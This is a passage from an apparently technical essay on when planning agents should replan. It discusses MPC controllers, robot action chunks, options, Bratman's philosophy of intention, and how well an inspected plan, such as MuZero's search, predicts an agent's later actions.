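So Zhang and colleagues gave the slower controller, which replanned every fourth step, as much computation per step as the one that replanned at every step. With eight rounds of sampling instead of two, it solved 34.2 tasks, about the same as replanning at every step. The extra computation had to go into more rounds, each of which builds on the last. With four times as many candidates per round instead, the slower controller solved only 23.5. At a quarter of the budget, replanning at every step also had no advantage. It solved 12.5 tasks with eight candidates per round, while the slower controller solved 16.8 with 32.

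The figure of 34.2 calls for some caution because Zhang and colleagues singled out the comparison after seeing the results, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from 5.5 tasks fewer to 6.7 more. They also did not test replanning at every step with eight rounds, which might have done better than either. The simulation ignored planning time, which on their computer was 19 milliseconds for a two-round plan and 77 for an eight-round plan. A real block might have moved by the time the longer search finished.

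### Does the timing of a replan matter?

Zhang and colleagues then tested four rules for deciding when to replan. The first triggers replanning when the observed positions differ from the predicted ones, much like AdaReP but with a fixed threshold. The second triggers it when several copies of the model make different predictions about the next step. The other two trigger it when contact between the pusher and the block changes, one using the current positions and the other using the model's predictions. All four trigger replanning after six steps in any case.

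A rule that replans more often will usually solve more tasks here, even if its timing is poor. The study therefore has two controls. The first replans at random on the same tasks, at the same overall rate as the rule. The second, the shuffled control, runs each task with the replanning schedule that the rule produced on a different task. If the rule replanned at steps 2, 3 and 7 on one task, the controller replans at those steps on another. At each step of the episode, the total number of replans across the 64 tasks is the same as under the rule, but their timing is unrelated to the task being run.

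The deviation rule, at the second lowest of the four thresholds tried, is typical of the cases where a rule seemed to work. It solved 27.1 tasks on average, compared with 22.2 for random replanning at the same rate, but the shuffled control also solved 27.1.

Zhang and colleagues tested 13 combinations of replanning rule and threshold. Four solved more tasks than random replanning, or two after a correction for the number of comparisons. None clearly beat its shuffled control, which used a replanning schedule from another task, probably because the rules and the shuffled schedules both replan more in the first ten steps, when most of the successes occur. A controller that replanned often at the start and rarely later might do as well as any of the rules, but Zhang and colleagues did not test one.

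The rule that predicts changes in contact fired on 88% of the steps at which contact was beginning or ending, as its designers intended. But at the threshold they had chosen in advance, it solved no more tasks than either control.

These results don't contradict AdaReP's savings. Cheng and colleagues showed that a controller can skip most replans with little loss in performance, while the shuffled control tests whether it matters which replans are skipped. They compared AdaReP only with replanning at every step, at fixed intervals and at a fixed threshold, so they leave that question open. It is also hard for a clever rule to show an advantage in the pushing study, because the tasks are all alike and nothing unexpected disturbs the block, which leaves few surprises for a trigger to respond to. The 95% intervals still allow for a rule beating its shuffled control by up to 3.8 tasks.

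Any such trigger is limited by the model that produces the new plans. In another test, Zhang and colleagues made the block slide a little farther after each push than it had in training. In the mildest case, the controller that replanned at every step solved 23.0 tasks, down from 33.7 under the original conditions. In the fourth case it solved 4.0, although the planner with exact predictions still solved 44. The deviation rule triggered replanning on 56% of the possible steps in the fourth case, up from 10% under the original conditions, but the controller using it solved only 4.3 tasks. Replanning more often did not help because every new plan came from the same wrong model.

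### When robots do better with longer chunks

Robots that execute action chunks must also choose m, but their plans come from a learned policy and often contain randomness. *Coupling Execution Horizon and Sampling Depth in Flow-Matching VLA Policies*, by Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), examines policies that start from random noise and refine it into a chunk of actions over several passes through a network. Each new query normally starts from new noise, so two chunks can differ even if the scene has hardly changed.

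One of these policies, π0, did better on a set of long simulated tasks when it committed to more actions at a time. It succeeded 74.8% of the time when it executed two actions from each chunk, 81.2% with five and 86.9% with 20. Executing more of each chunk also reduced the average computing time per action from 14.3 milliseconds with five actions to 3.6 with 20.

The best length depended on how the policy generated its chunks. With two refinement passes instead of the usual ten, the chunks varied about half as much from one sample to the next. Success then fell slightly, to 78.5%, when the robot executed five actions before replanning, but rose to 90.5% when it executed 20. Yang and colleagues explain that an unusual chunk can carry the arm far off course over 20 actions without feedback, so less variation is better.

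Dithering caused by new noise at every query probably doesn't fully explain why frequent replanning fails. In an experiment in the same paper, Yang and colleagues removed this source of dithering by reusing the same noise for every query, and success with five actions fell from 81.2% to 42.3%. They think varying the noise helps the robot recover when an earlier attempt has gone wrong.

Executing more actions before replanning does not always improve results. On 50 two-armed tasks, π0 succeeded 37.0% of the time when it executed 10 actions, 43.2% with 25 and 33.9% with the full 50. A newer policy, π0.5, did best with 10 actions, succeeding 73.8% of the time, compared with 71.7% with 25 and 57.7% with 50. When a real robot had to pick a toy tomato off a turntable moving at about 8 centimetres per second, executing whole chunks failed badly however the policy generated them, because the tomato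 had moved since the chunk began.

Training can also make a policy depend on executing its whole plan before replanning. In *Three Steps at a Time*, Korniak, Dybek and colleagues (2026) trained agents to output a chunk of three actions at once and to judge whether the whole chunk would lead to a goal. Replanning after every action was slightly better on average than executing all three for agents trained on a fixed set of recorded data. For agents that gathered their own experience, replanning after every action was worse than executing the full chunk, and also worse than training without chunks. Chunk length was the same in both cases, so whether replanning more often helps can depend on how the agent learned.

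### Choosing the length of each chunk

A fixed m also fixes when the replans happen. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Replan?*, isolated this effect with a policy that executes 50 actions at a time. They shortened only the first chunk, which shifts all later replans without changing the gap between them. On one task, placing a pair of shoes, success ranged from 80% to 92% depending on the shift. Across 50 tasks, average success was 82.50% with the worst shift for each task and 93.65% with the best. Chance must account for some of the difference, because they picked these shifts in hindsight from 50 possibilities per task. Still, it makes sense for a robot to look again just before it closes its gripper.

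Their remedy is a small network that decides how much of each chunk to execute. The possible lengths run from 15 to 50 actions in steps of 5, and the network gives a probability of continuing from each length to the next. If every probability is 0.8, the robot has a 64% chance of executing at least 25 actions and a 21% chance of executing all 50. This resembles the termination condition β of an option, except that the network makes all these decisions when the policy produces the chunk, so new observations during execution cannot end the chunk early.

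Xu and colleagues trained the network on whether the robot completed its task. They added a bonus for using fewer queries, which works much like a deliberation cost. The average success rate on the 50 tasks rose from 89.88% to 93.94%. On a real robot, it rose from 74% to 92% for grasping a bottle and from 44% to 84% for hanging up a mug.

*Commit While Futures Agree* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) chooses how much of a chunk to execute without further training the policy. The method samples several chunks and uses a world model to predict what each would lead to. If the predicted futures stay close together, the robot can safely execute more, because it makes little difference which chunk it follows. The method replans at the point where the futures start to diverge faster. It also picks the chunk whose predicted future is closest to the average.

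On 24 simulated tasks, this raised π0.5's success rate from 88.1%, with a fixed length of five actions, to 93.5%. Adapting the length without the special choice of chunk gave 91.3%. But Li and colleagues also tried other fixed lengths, and executing eight actions every time gave 92.9%. The full method succeeded only three more times than that in 480 attempts, which is a smaller difference than the one between two sets of runs at the original length of five.

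## Where the effective decision sits

Suppose a robot plans a route ten blocks ahead but drives only one block before replanning. Whether it has decided anything about the other nine depends on what counts as a decision.

### A test for decisions

The effective decision over a stretch of behaviour is the computation whose change would alter what the agent does over that stretch. We can identify it by changing the result of one computation, letting everything else run as usual, and seeing what the agent does differently. The length of the stretch matters because some changes affect the next action and soon fade, while others affect everything the agent does from then on.

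On its own, the test counts too many things as decisions. The robot's motor software turns a desired speed into a voltage, and a fault in it could alter the route, but nobody would say that the software decides where the robot goes. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a stricter condition, under which something counts as a decision if the rule behind it would adapt to a change in the decision's consequences, and would stop adapting if the decision no longer had any effects.

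Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, with cheese usually on the right. If the cheese were usually on the left and the mouse learned this, it would go left. If its choice didn't affect where it ended up, it would have no reason to respond to the cheese. The motor software fails this condition because it produces the same voltage for a given speed wherever the customer lives.

### Changing one part at a time

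The two-step version of the small control problem from the discussion of MPC, with a final cost of x², shows how the test works. From a state of 10, the controller plans control inputs of −6 and then −2, but because it replans at every step, it passes through states of 4, 1.6 and 0.64.

| Change | Next action | Next three states |
|---|---|---|
| None | −6 | 4, 1.6, 0.64 |
| Replace the first action with −5, once | −5 | 5, 2, 0.8 |
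| Overwrite the planned second action after planning | −6 | 4, 1.6, 0.64 |
| Forbid a second action during planning, every time | −6.67 | 3.33, 1.11, 0.37 |
| Remove the final cost | −5 | 5, 2.5, 1.25 |

The later actions in a plan affect behaviour only while the controller is choosing the first one. For example, if the plan can't include an action at the second step, the controller makes a larger correction at the first. Once the controller has chosen the first action, changing the rest of the plan has no effect unless the solver starts its next search from it.

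Replacing the first action once and removing the final cost both give a first action of −5 and a state of 5, but their later effects differ. After the single replacement, later corrections shrink the gap from the original trajectory by 60% at each step. Removing the final cost weakens every correction, and by the third step the state is almost twice what it would have been. Over a long run, the final cost therefore matters far more than any single action.

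MuZero's trained network has a similar role to the final cost in model predictive control, since every search uses its policy and value estimates. An option's termination condition is harder to classify, because some compare alternatives and others only test whether the agent has reached a certain state.

### The argument that only the next action is decided

There is a simple argument that a replanning agent never decides more than one action:

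1. A decision settles what the agent will do.
2. After the first action, the agent will compute the rest of its plan again.
3. The rest of the present plan therefore settles nothing.
4. So the agent has decided only its next action.

A plan could "settle" a question in the sense that the agent treats the question as closed unless something reopens it. This meaning comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who writes in *Rational Planning Agency* that prior plans "settle practical questions about the future". Someone who has booked a flight has settled how to travel, although they could still cancel. "Settles" could also have the stronger meaning "guarantees", but then the argument would imply that the robot has not decided even its next block, since a wheel may slip.

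A pure replanner leaves every question open, so the tail of its plan settles nothing in this sense either. The argument therefore looks strong for the standard case. Its weak points are the assumption that the agent always recomputes the tail and the inference from "the tail settles nothing" to "only the next action is decided".

### When replanning always returns the old plan

With the exact final cost and no disturbances, the controller plans −6.18 and then −2.36, and chooses −2.36 again when it replans. It behaves the same way as an agent that carries out the whole plan without observing the state along the way. The same is true of any agent with an exact model and time-consistent goals.

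The two agents still differ under the test. If someone overwrites the stored −2.36 with zero, the committed controller applies zero and the replanner applies −2.36. The old tail was an accurate forecast of the replanner's next action but didn't cause it, since the model and the costs produced both.

Although the tail of the plan doesn't determine later actions, the model and the costs fix the whole course at the start if there are no surprises. Changing the fifth action would require changing the model or the costs, or disturbing the state on the way.

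This also requires the agent to break ties the same way every time, since otherwise even a replanner with perfect values could switch between equally good plans. Kenton and colleagues need the same assumption for their theorem, so they give each agent a fixed order of preference among equally good rules.

An agent can also output one action at a time and still evaluate its whole future policy. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) studies agents whose actions are evidence about hidden facts. In one example, a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats, so petting a kitten is evidence of being infected. Suppose an agent will get its test result for the parasite today and meet a kitten tomorrow. One version of the theory uses only the next action as evidence, so tomorrow's petting does not yet count. Another uses the whole future policy,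 so an agent that plans to pet the kitten already expects a worse result today. The second agent's plan for tomorrow changes what it expects from its next action, even if it will replan tomorrow.

### An action that cannot be undone

Suppose the first of the robot's ten blocks takes it through a one-way tunnel to the other side of a river, with no route back. It will replan the other nine blocks, perhaps several times, but every new plan will start and end on the far side.

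Here the next action affects the rest of the trip, not just the next block. In the control problem, the effect of changing one action faded within a few steps, but here the two courses stay apart however often the robot replans. The tail of the plan also had a lasting effect, because the robot entered the tunnel to reach a route beyond it. If that route turns out to be closed, the robot can change its plan, but it will already be in the tunnel.

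The point of no return may come before anything visible happens. Lee's cart needs 0.25 metres to stop, so it will enter the safety zone by the wall unless it starts braking at least that far from the zone's edge. When it reaches that distance, its plan may well be to brake a little later. By the test, though, its failure to brake at that point is the effective decision to enter the zone, and the plans it makes after that can only change how fast it goes in.

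The agent chose one action, but how much it decided depends on which futures that action rules out. The number of actions it executes before replanning is a poor guide to this.

### Keeping the old plan in reserve

A controller that keeps the rest of its last plan as a fallback will not always recompute that tail. If the solver fails independently at one step in a hundred, the controller has a 1% chance of carrying out the plan's second action and a 0.01% chance of carrying out its third. The controller uses the tail only when the solver does not return a better answer in time, so overwriting the tail would change the agent's behaviour in those cases.

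A controller can give the old plan more weight by switching only when the new plan is better by some margin. In the control problem with final cost x², the state after the first action is 4. Continuing with the old plan's −2 and adding −1 at the end has a total cost of 26, while the best new plan, which starts with −2.4, has a total cost of 25.6. With a margin of 0.5, the controller keeps the old plan and applies −2. It computed that action one step earlier, so the effective decision over these two steps is the original plan together with the switching rule.

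The standard stability proof relies on the controller having a fallback available, even if the controller never executes it. The fallback supports a guarantee about the cost of the next plan, but that guarantee does not determine which actions the plan will contain.

### A controller that plans nothing when it acts

In *The explicit linear quadratic regulator for constrained systems*, Bemporad, Morari and colleagues (2002) developed an algorithm that solves the MPC problem in advance for every state of interest. It applies to linear systems with quadratic costs and linear limits. The result is a continuous function made of linear pieces. To act, the controller finds the piece that applies to the current state and evaluates it, without any further planning. Engineers call this explicit MPC.

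The control problem is small enough to solve this way by hand. With a final cost of x² and a limit of 5 on the size of each action, the complete solution is:

| State x | First action | Second action in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Below −15 | 5 | 5 |
| −15 to −8.33 | 5 | −(x + 5)/2 |
| −8.33 to 8.33 | −0.6x | −0.2x |
| 8.33 to 15 | −5 | −(x − 5)/2 |
| Above 15 | −5 | −5 |

At x = 10 this gives −5 and then −2.5, just as solving the problem on the spot would. The controller never uses the last column, so an engineer can delete it and merge the rows that share a first action. Three rows remain: 5, −0.6x and −5. (Realistic problems need many more. The number of pieces typically grows exponentially with the number of limits, so the method suits small systems with one or two inputs.)

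The simplified table stores none of a plan's later actions, and the controller using it recomputes nothing. Yet it takes the same action in every state as a controller that replans at every step. Their behaviour alone would be an odd basis for saying that one decides a single action at a time while the other made all its decisions at design time.

The two controllers behave differently when something other than the state changes. If an engineer removes the final cost while both are running at x = 5, the controller that plans switches from −3 to −2.5, but the one with the table keeps applying −3 until somebody computes a new table. A table can include the target as an extra input, which lets the controller respond to a new target at once, but in the standard method a change to the model or the cost weights requires a new table.

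Kenton and colleagues similarly argue that an existing thermostat isn't an agent by their definition, because it wouldn't adapt if the heater started to cool the room. The thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room. By the same reasoning, the table counts as an agent only together with the engineers who computed it.

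But planning at every step does not by itself make a controller adaptive. Suppose someone reverses the motor's wiring, so that each action moves the state the wrong way. Starting from x = 5, the planning controller and the table both apply −3, which moves the state to 8, and then −4.8, which moves it to 12.8. The planning controller recovers only if its model also changes. It can respond to changes in the world that reach it through its state, model or costs, while the table can respond only through its inputs.

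A trained policy resembles the table, but its actions aren't guaranteed to match those that planning would have produced. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the training process counts as an agent while the frozen policy, in general, does not. MuZero is an intermediate case. It searches before every action, but in Atari it plays well using its policy network alone, so training has already largely determined its actions there. In Go, the search still changes the result a good deal.

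### One decision or many inside an option

The opposite problem arises when a robot has chosen an option such as "drive to the station". Overwriting that choice with "drive to the market" at the start would change the whole drive. Swapping the robot's rankings of the two destinations halfway there would change nothing until the option ended. The effective decision for the drive therefore seems to be the one made at the start.

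But the robot also applies the termination condition β after every block, and Sutton and colleagues write of "termination decisions". Changing the result at any crossing would end the option there. Whether this amounts to a fresh decision depends on what β takes into account:

- If β is 1 at the station and 0 elsewhere, it only recognises a place. It would give the same results if the station had closed, so it fails the stricter condition of Kenton and colleagues.
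- If β depends on whether continuing is worth more than choosing again, the robot reopens the question at every crossing. It may continue to the station, but only because the station wins each time.

If an option has a constant probability β between 0 and 1 of ending at each step, the influence of the first choice declines over time. With β = 0.1, the option has a 35% chance of still running after ten steps. With β = 0, as Harutyunyan and colleagues note, the option never ends, so the first choice settles which policy the agent follows from then on.

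*The Option-Critic Architecture* (2016) describes option-critic's training rule for the learned termination condition β as a gradual form of option interruption, but the algorithm compares the options during training. When the agent acts, it evaluates a stored function, much as explicit MPC does, so what looks like a decision at every step may have been made long before, in training.

It may also make little difference. In one experiment, *When Do Options Help?* compares agents that learned when to end their options with agents forced to choose again after every action. The task is to reach a doorway in a four-room grid, with each attempt cut off at 1,000 steps:

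| Number of options | Steps to goal, learned termination | Steps to goal, new choice after every action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 962.5 | 963.2 |
| 2 | 821.4 | 822.3 |
| 4 | 377.2 | 384.4 |
| 8 | 117.4 | 122.5 |

More options helped a great deal, but for each number of options the two kinds of agent did about equally well, so the benefit of extra options didn't depend on sticking with one. The results were more mixed when the task gave a reward only at the goal. In that version, during training, learned termination reduced the number of steps by 12% to 24% with two options but increased it by 11% to 37% with eight.

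One can test whether an earlier choice still affects an agent by bringing it to the same state by two different routes. A robot following an option may turn one way at a crossing if it is heading for the station and another way if it is heading for the market. A pure replanner with no stored plan turns the same way whatever it was doing before. This difference depends on how the state is defined, though. Harb and colleagues treat the physical state and the current option as one larger state, and under that definition the options agent's behaviour also depends only on its current state.

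### Intentions that resist reconsideration

Philosophers have argued about a human version of this problem. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman asks why people form intentions for the future when they could "just cross our bridges when we come to them". He answers that thinking takes time, so it helps to do some of it in advance, and that people need to coordinate with each other and with their own later activities.

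Bratman gives the example of intending to fly home on Sunday evening. He still has to work out how to get to the airport, and his other intentions narrow the options. Because he has arranged to meet a friend that afternoon, he needn't consider the afternoon limousine and only has to choose between a taxi and a bus. He couldn't plan this way if he kept asking whether to fly home on Sunday. Bratman therefore treats resistance to reconsideration as a defining feature of intention.

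Donald Davidson held the rival view. He compared an intention about the future to an interim report. In his view, it reflects what seems best on present information and is not binding once that information changes. A pure replanner's plan fits this description almost exactly.

Bratman objects that reconsidering takes effort. Suppose he has decided to go to the theatre and finds on arrival that the tickets cost more than he expected. If he thought it over, he might slightly prefer a concert, but the effort of working this out could outweigh the gain. It can then be reasonable to act on an intention that he would have dropped had he stopped to think. Similarly, switching from −2 to −2.4 saves 0.4, so if the computation needed to solve the problem again outweighs that saving, the controller should carry on without solving it. A controller that solves it anyway and then applies a margin gets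 the stability without reducing computation.

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned this account into a design for artificial agents. New possibilities come from reasoning about how to carry out current plans and from noticing changes in the world. They then pass through two checks that run in parallel:

1. A compatibility filter tests whether the possibility fits the agent's existing plans. If it does, the agent considers it.
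2. An override mechanism looks for signs that an incompatible possibility is important enough to consider anyway. If it finds one, the agent weighs the possibility against its existing plan.

The agent ignores an incompatible possibility unless it triggers an override. Both checks must take much less computation than full deliberation, or they would save nothing.

Bratman and colleagues illustrate the design with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets off to replace the picture tube of a faulty display. If it finds that someone has turned the contrast down, reconsidering is worthwhile, because turning it up again is far cheaper than a new tube. If it finds that the old tube can be repaired, and repair is slightly better than replacement, working this out may take more time than it saves. In that case, Rosie would do better to replace the tube and move on to the next job.

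No override mechanism is right in every case. Bratman and colleagues point out that an agent that deliberated only when doing so would lead to a worthwhile change would not need to deliberate, because it could accept every possibility that triggered an override. A designer has to choose between more wasted deliberation and more missed opportunities.

### Can stable goals do the same job?

On this view, a pure replanner cannot treat a question as settled. It puts as much effort into a decision the hundredth time it considers it as the first, its plans don't narrow down what it considers next, and other agents that rely on its current plan can't be sure it will keep to that plan.

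Stable goals and accurate values can provide the same coherence as commitment. The controller with the exact final cost keeps to the same plan even though it replans at every step. Bratman accepts that an intention can be stable without any special resistance to reconsideration, because thinking again leads to the same conclusion if the reasons for the intention are as strong as before. Bratman and colleagues also allow that an idealised agent with unlimited resources might compute the best course of action at every instant. Much of the case for commitment therefore rests on the time and resources that thinking takes, and it weakens as computation gets faster relative to events.

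Coordination is harder to get from values alone. Suppose two robots have to meet, and the station and the market are equally good places. If each chooses at random, they will go to different places half the time, however stable their values are. They need an agreement on one place that both can rely on. A replanner can use such an agreement if its state includes a record of it and its objective penalizes failing to turn up. It will then keep the appointment for as long as doing so is worth it, though the record now serves part of the function of an intention.

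A puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka separates stable values from commitment more sharply. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink an unpleasant but harmless toxin the next afternoon. The payment depends only on the intention, and you will know in the morning whether you have the money, so by the afternoon you have nothing to gain from drinking. An agent that will choose afresh that afternoon can foresee that it won't drink. It therefore can't form the intention and doesn't get paid, even though its values never change and nothing surprises it.

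Edward McClennen argued that a reasonable agent should adopt a policy of carrying out such plans, and so should drink. Bratman disagrees. He thinks it is a kind of rule-worship to stick to a general policy when abandoning it is obviously better and one has no reason to distrust one's own judgement. But he suggests that the designers of an artificial agent may be in a different position, because they can build in whichever strategy of reconsideration works best in the long run. Their reasoning remains consistent even if the agent acts against its own later calculations.

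### The answer at each time scale

Sutton and colleagues describe a traveller who decides whether to visit a distant city, then whether to fly or drive, then whether to call a taxi, and so on down to the movements of dialling a telephone. No single one of these is the real decision. Each is the effective decision over a different stretch of behaviour, and the same is true of the artificial agents:

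| Stretch of behaviour | Agent that replans at every step | Agent that follows options |
|---|---|---|
| The next action | The latest round of planning | The policy of the current option |
| The next several actions | The objective, terminal value and model, applied again at each step | The choice of option, until the termination condition ends it |
| The whole task | The objective, terminal value and model | The values used to choose options, and the set of options available |
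| Every task it will face | The design or training process | The design or training process |

In the top row, a replanning agent decides only its next action. The current round of planning also settles part of what happens over the next several actions if the agent can't undo the first one, keeps its old plan as a fallback, or protects that plan with a margin.

If an options agent's termination condition compares values at every step, the effective decision for the next several actions becomes the latest comparison, as it is for a replanner. With explicit MPC or a frozen policy, the design or training process has already fixed the response to every state, so even the next action depends only on that process and the agent's current state.

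## What can be learned by inspecting a plan

An observer who looks inside an agent may find a route, a tree of hidden states or only the name of an option. How far this helps to predict the agent depends on three properties of the plan:

- Legibility is whether a person can read it.
- Fidelity is how closely the agent's later behaviour matches it.
- Coverage is how far ahead it reaches.

A plan can be legible, accurate or long enough to show the outcome that matters without being all three. The procrastinating agent of Lamont and colleagues had a legible ten-step plan, but for 200 steps it never went on to the second action it had planned. Lee's cart can have a legible and accurate plan that ends five centimetres short of the safety zone the cart is bound to enter, because the plan covers only a tenth of a second. MuZero may play the moves its search favoured even though nobody can tell which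 positions its hidden states represent.

| | Legibility | Fidelity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller that plans in physical states | High | High for the next action, often lower for later ones | H steps |
| MuZero | Low without a decoder | High over five moves in one test | Varies by branch, deepest where the search looked most |
| Agent that follows options | Good for the destination if the option has a clear end, often poor for the route | High if the agent finishes its options, lower if it interrupts them | To the end of the option |

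### A readable trajectory that will change

A model predictive controller for a vehicle plans positions, speeds and braking forces, so an engineer can check whether any planned position is too close to a wall. If the controller replans at every step, it carries out only the first step of each plan, and the later steps are a forecast. Someone who approves a ten-step plan has therefore approved only its first step, and would need to review the plans that follow to approve later actions. The later steps can still help explain the first. For example, they may show that a delivery robot is driving away from the customer's door because it is heading for a bridge.

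An engineer can measure the quality of the forecast from the controller's logs, by comparing the action planned for a later step with the action the controller took when it got there:

revision gap = | action taken at step t + k − action planned for that step at step t |

In the two-step control example, the controller planned −2 for the second step but applied −2.4, a gap of 0.4, or 20% of the planned action. With the exact final cost, the gap is zero.

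The gap between planned and applied actions can grow along the plan. With a three-step horizon and a final cost of x², the controller at x = 10 plans −6.15, −2.31 and −0.77. Without disturbances, it applies −6.15, −2.37 and −0.91. The gap is about 3% of the planned action at the second step and 18% at the third.

A large gap isn't always a fault. When someone shoved the system to 7, the controller applied −4.2 instead of −2, and most of the 2.2 gap came from a sensible response to the shove. An engineer can separate the effect of the shove from that of the moving horizon by rerunning the planner from the state that the old plan predicted. Any gap that remains comes from the moving horizon.

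Small revisions can also add up so that a controller never completes its plan. In *LePlanner*, Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026) describe controllers trained to reach a goal at the end of their planning horizon. Each replan resets the deadline, so the controller keeps approaching the goal but putting off its arrival, even though each plan shows it arriving on time. They call this "horizon-reset procrastination". To fix it, they take each training goal from a known number of steps ahead in a recording, and penalise the controller for being away from the goal at that step or afterwards. When pushing a T-shaped object, the resulting controller succeeded 94% of the time if it replanned after every block of actions and 88% if it replanned after every five blocks.

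A planner using the cross-entropy method improved from 34% to 90% on the same task when it replanned less often. Procrastination may explain the improvement, but Zhang and colleagues found that frequent replanning helped a similar planner on a similar task, so the effect of replanning evidently depends on the details of the setup.

### Decoding MuZero's imagined states

An observer needs a decoder to read MuZero's hidden states. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero together with a decoder that turns a hidden state back into a board or a screen. They did this separately for 9×9 Go, Gomoku (a game of getting five stones in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong.

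During training, they ran the dynamics function forward for five steps along the actions of a recorded game and penalised any difference between the decoded pictures and the real ones. They weighted this penalty 25 times as heavily for the Atari games as for the board games. They also added a term that pulled each imagined hidden state towards the one the representation function produced from the real screen at that step.

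They then decoded imagined states 1, 5, 10 and 20 steps ahead. In Go and Gomoku, the decoded boards were accurate over short distances but blurry by step 20. They still followed the general course of the game, even when the model imagined all of it from the first move. The Atari screens were less accurate, especially for small moving objects such as the ball in Pong and the ghosts in Ms. Pacman. They broadly followed the real game for five imagined steps and then degraded badly, perhaps because training never went beyond five steps.

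The decoder left out some objects, such as the ball in Breakout, even when it was showing the current state and the model had not yet predicted anything. The agent still played Breakout well, so the hidden state presumably held some information about the ball that the decoder failed to recover. A blurred picture may therefore be a fault in the decoder rather than in the agent's model.

Legibility had no consistent cost in playing strength:

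| Game | Measure | With decoder | Without decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Elo rating | 1,089 | 1,000 |
| Gomoku | Elo rating | 1,049 | 1,000 |
| Breakout | Score | 359 | 383 |
| Ms. Pacman | Score | 4,529 | 3,733 |
| Pong | Score | 19.7 | 20.1 |

But training with a decoder also affects the hidden states, so the experiment is evidence that engineers can build a partly legible MuZero, but weaker evidence of how legible an ordinary one is.

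### Wrong futures and good moves

When Guei and colleagues decoded a whole search tree in Gomoku, they found impossible positions. Some branches placed a stone on an occupied point, and others continued after the game was over. In one, White completed five in a row after Black had won, but this didn't change the estimated value. In general, the values stayed accurate for about ten imagined steps past the end of a game. An observer who finds impossible positions in the tree therefore can't conclude that the chosen move is bad.

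Averaging is part of the reason. Suppose a move is worth 0.5, and a search estimates its value from four imagined futures as 0.8, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.3. Each estimate is wrong, but they average 0.5. In Go, Guei and colleagues found that averages over 15 or 30 imagined steps had much smaller errors than single predictions, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled. In Pong, averaging made little difference, but the errors stayed within a limited range.

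They conclude that the search corrects for errors in the model, though "compensates" may be more accurate, since each imagined future is as wrong as before. This compensation has limits. Larger searches made the Go and Gomoku agents stronger and did not change the Pong agent's performance, but performance in Breakout and Ms. Pacman fell once the search reached thousands of simulations.

He and colleagues tested how well MuZero's model could guide a search without help from the other networks. They gave every action the same prior probability and estimated the value of a position by playing random actions inside the model. This search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. It worked to some degree in Cart Pole, but far less well than the same search in the real simulator. When they restored the learned policy prior and ran enough simulations, the search did better than the policy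 alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout.

The model is least accurate for actions the agent rarely takes, so its predictions are more reliable for moves the agent favours than for moves it rejected. This is a problem because investigators often want to know about the rejected moves, for instance whether a safer one would have worked. Even for the agent's usual behaviour, the prediction errors grew with the length of the sequence.

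### Predicting MuZero's next five moves

Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured how much MuZero's plan helps predict its future actions in Sokoban. They trained a separate network to predict the agent's next five actions and counted a prediction as correct only if all five were right. Given only the current state and action, the network was correct 40% of the time. When it was also given the most-visited path from MuZero's search, this rose to 87%. If every action were equally hard to predict and the errors were independent, these figures would correspond to 83% and 97% accuracy per action.

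MuZero ran a new search before each of those actions, so it could depart from its earlier plan. The plans were still informative because successive searches mostly agreed, which is easier in a puzzle with no randomness. The predictor could also learn to allow for the plans' usual errors, so the 87% is not the share of plans that MuZero followed exactly.

Chung and colleagues compared reading an agent's plan with predicting its actions by running a copy of its policy inside a learned model of the game. For two agents that do not plan explicitly, simulation predicted actions even better than MuZero's plans did, as long as the model was accurate. When they made the models worse, by shrinking them or adding randomness to the game, simulation generally lost more accuracy than plan-reading. A readable plan is therefore most useful to an observer who lacks an accurate model.

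### What an option reveals

An agent that follows options gives an observer each option's label, its termination condition and a prediction of where it will end. If the option is "drive to the station", a dispatcher may need no other information.

An option's outcome model is easy to misread because its prediction combines the chance of arrival with the travel time. In the earlier example, the robot was certain to reach the station, but the model gave a discounted figure of 0.70. Storing the two quantities separately would make the model easier for people to read.

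Learned options usually have numbers instead of names, so an observer has to work out what "option 3" does from where it tends to stop. If the option has the same 10% chance of stopping in every state, the observer can estimate from its termination condition how long it will last, but not where it will end.

The option's policy gives an action for every state, but if the policy is a neural network, a person can't read the route from it without simulating the drive.

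How well a plan predicts an agent's behavior depends on whether the agent finishes the options it starts. In the landmark task of Sutton and colleagues, the interrupting agent shortened its route by switching options before it reached a landmark, so it often never got to the place where its current option was predicted to end.

### When the destination matters more than the route

Suppose the customer's door is five blocks east and five blocks north of the robot. There are 252 shortest routes, and if the customer only cares whether the parcel arrives, it doesn't matter which one the robot takes. A correct prediction of the address remains correct when a van forces a detour. A step-by-step forecast is more likely to be wrong, because even if each of its ten steps has an independent 95% chance of being right, the whole forecast has only about a 60% chance.

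The steps matter more when harm can happen on the way, or when others have to move around the robot. A robot that delivers its parcel as predicted may still take a short cut through a playground. The observer can ask whether the robot will enter the playground within the next ten steps, which is easier to answer than where exactly it will be at each step.

Chung and colleagues tested this kind of prediction by painting a random empty square blue and trying to predict whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. MuZero's plans helped the predictor, but the internal activations of the two agents without explicit planners did not. They suggest that those agents ignored the blue square because it had no effect on their reward. MuZero's plans included the square because the researchers had trained its model to predict the whole image, which the standard version does not do. How well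 a plan predicts an outcome therefore depends on how well the model represents the things the observer cares about, and a model trained on reward alone may leave them out.

### Holding a replanner to its announced plan

Vehicles that move in formation need to know each other's plans, even though every vehicle keeps replanning. Dunbar and Murray (2006), in *Distributed receding horizon control for multi-vehicle formation stabilization*, solved this by limiting how far each vehicle may depart from what it told its neighbours:

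1. Each vehicle carries out the beginning of its current plan.
2. It sends its neighbours the rest of that plan, extended at the end by a backup rule.
3. At the next update, all the vehicles replan at the same moment, and each assumes that its neighbours will do what they announced.
4. Each vehicle's new trajectory must stay within δ²κ of its announced one throughout the period they share, where δ is the time between updates and κ is a constant.

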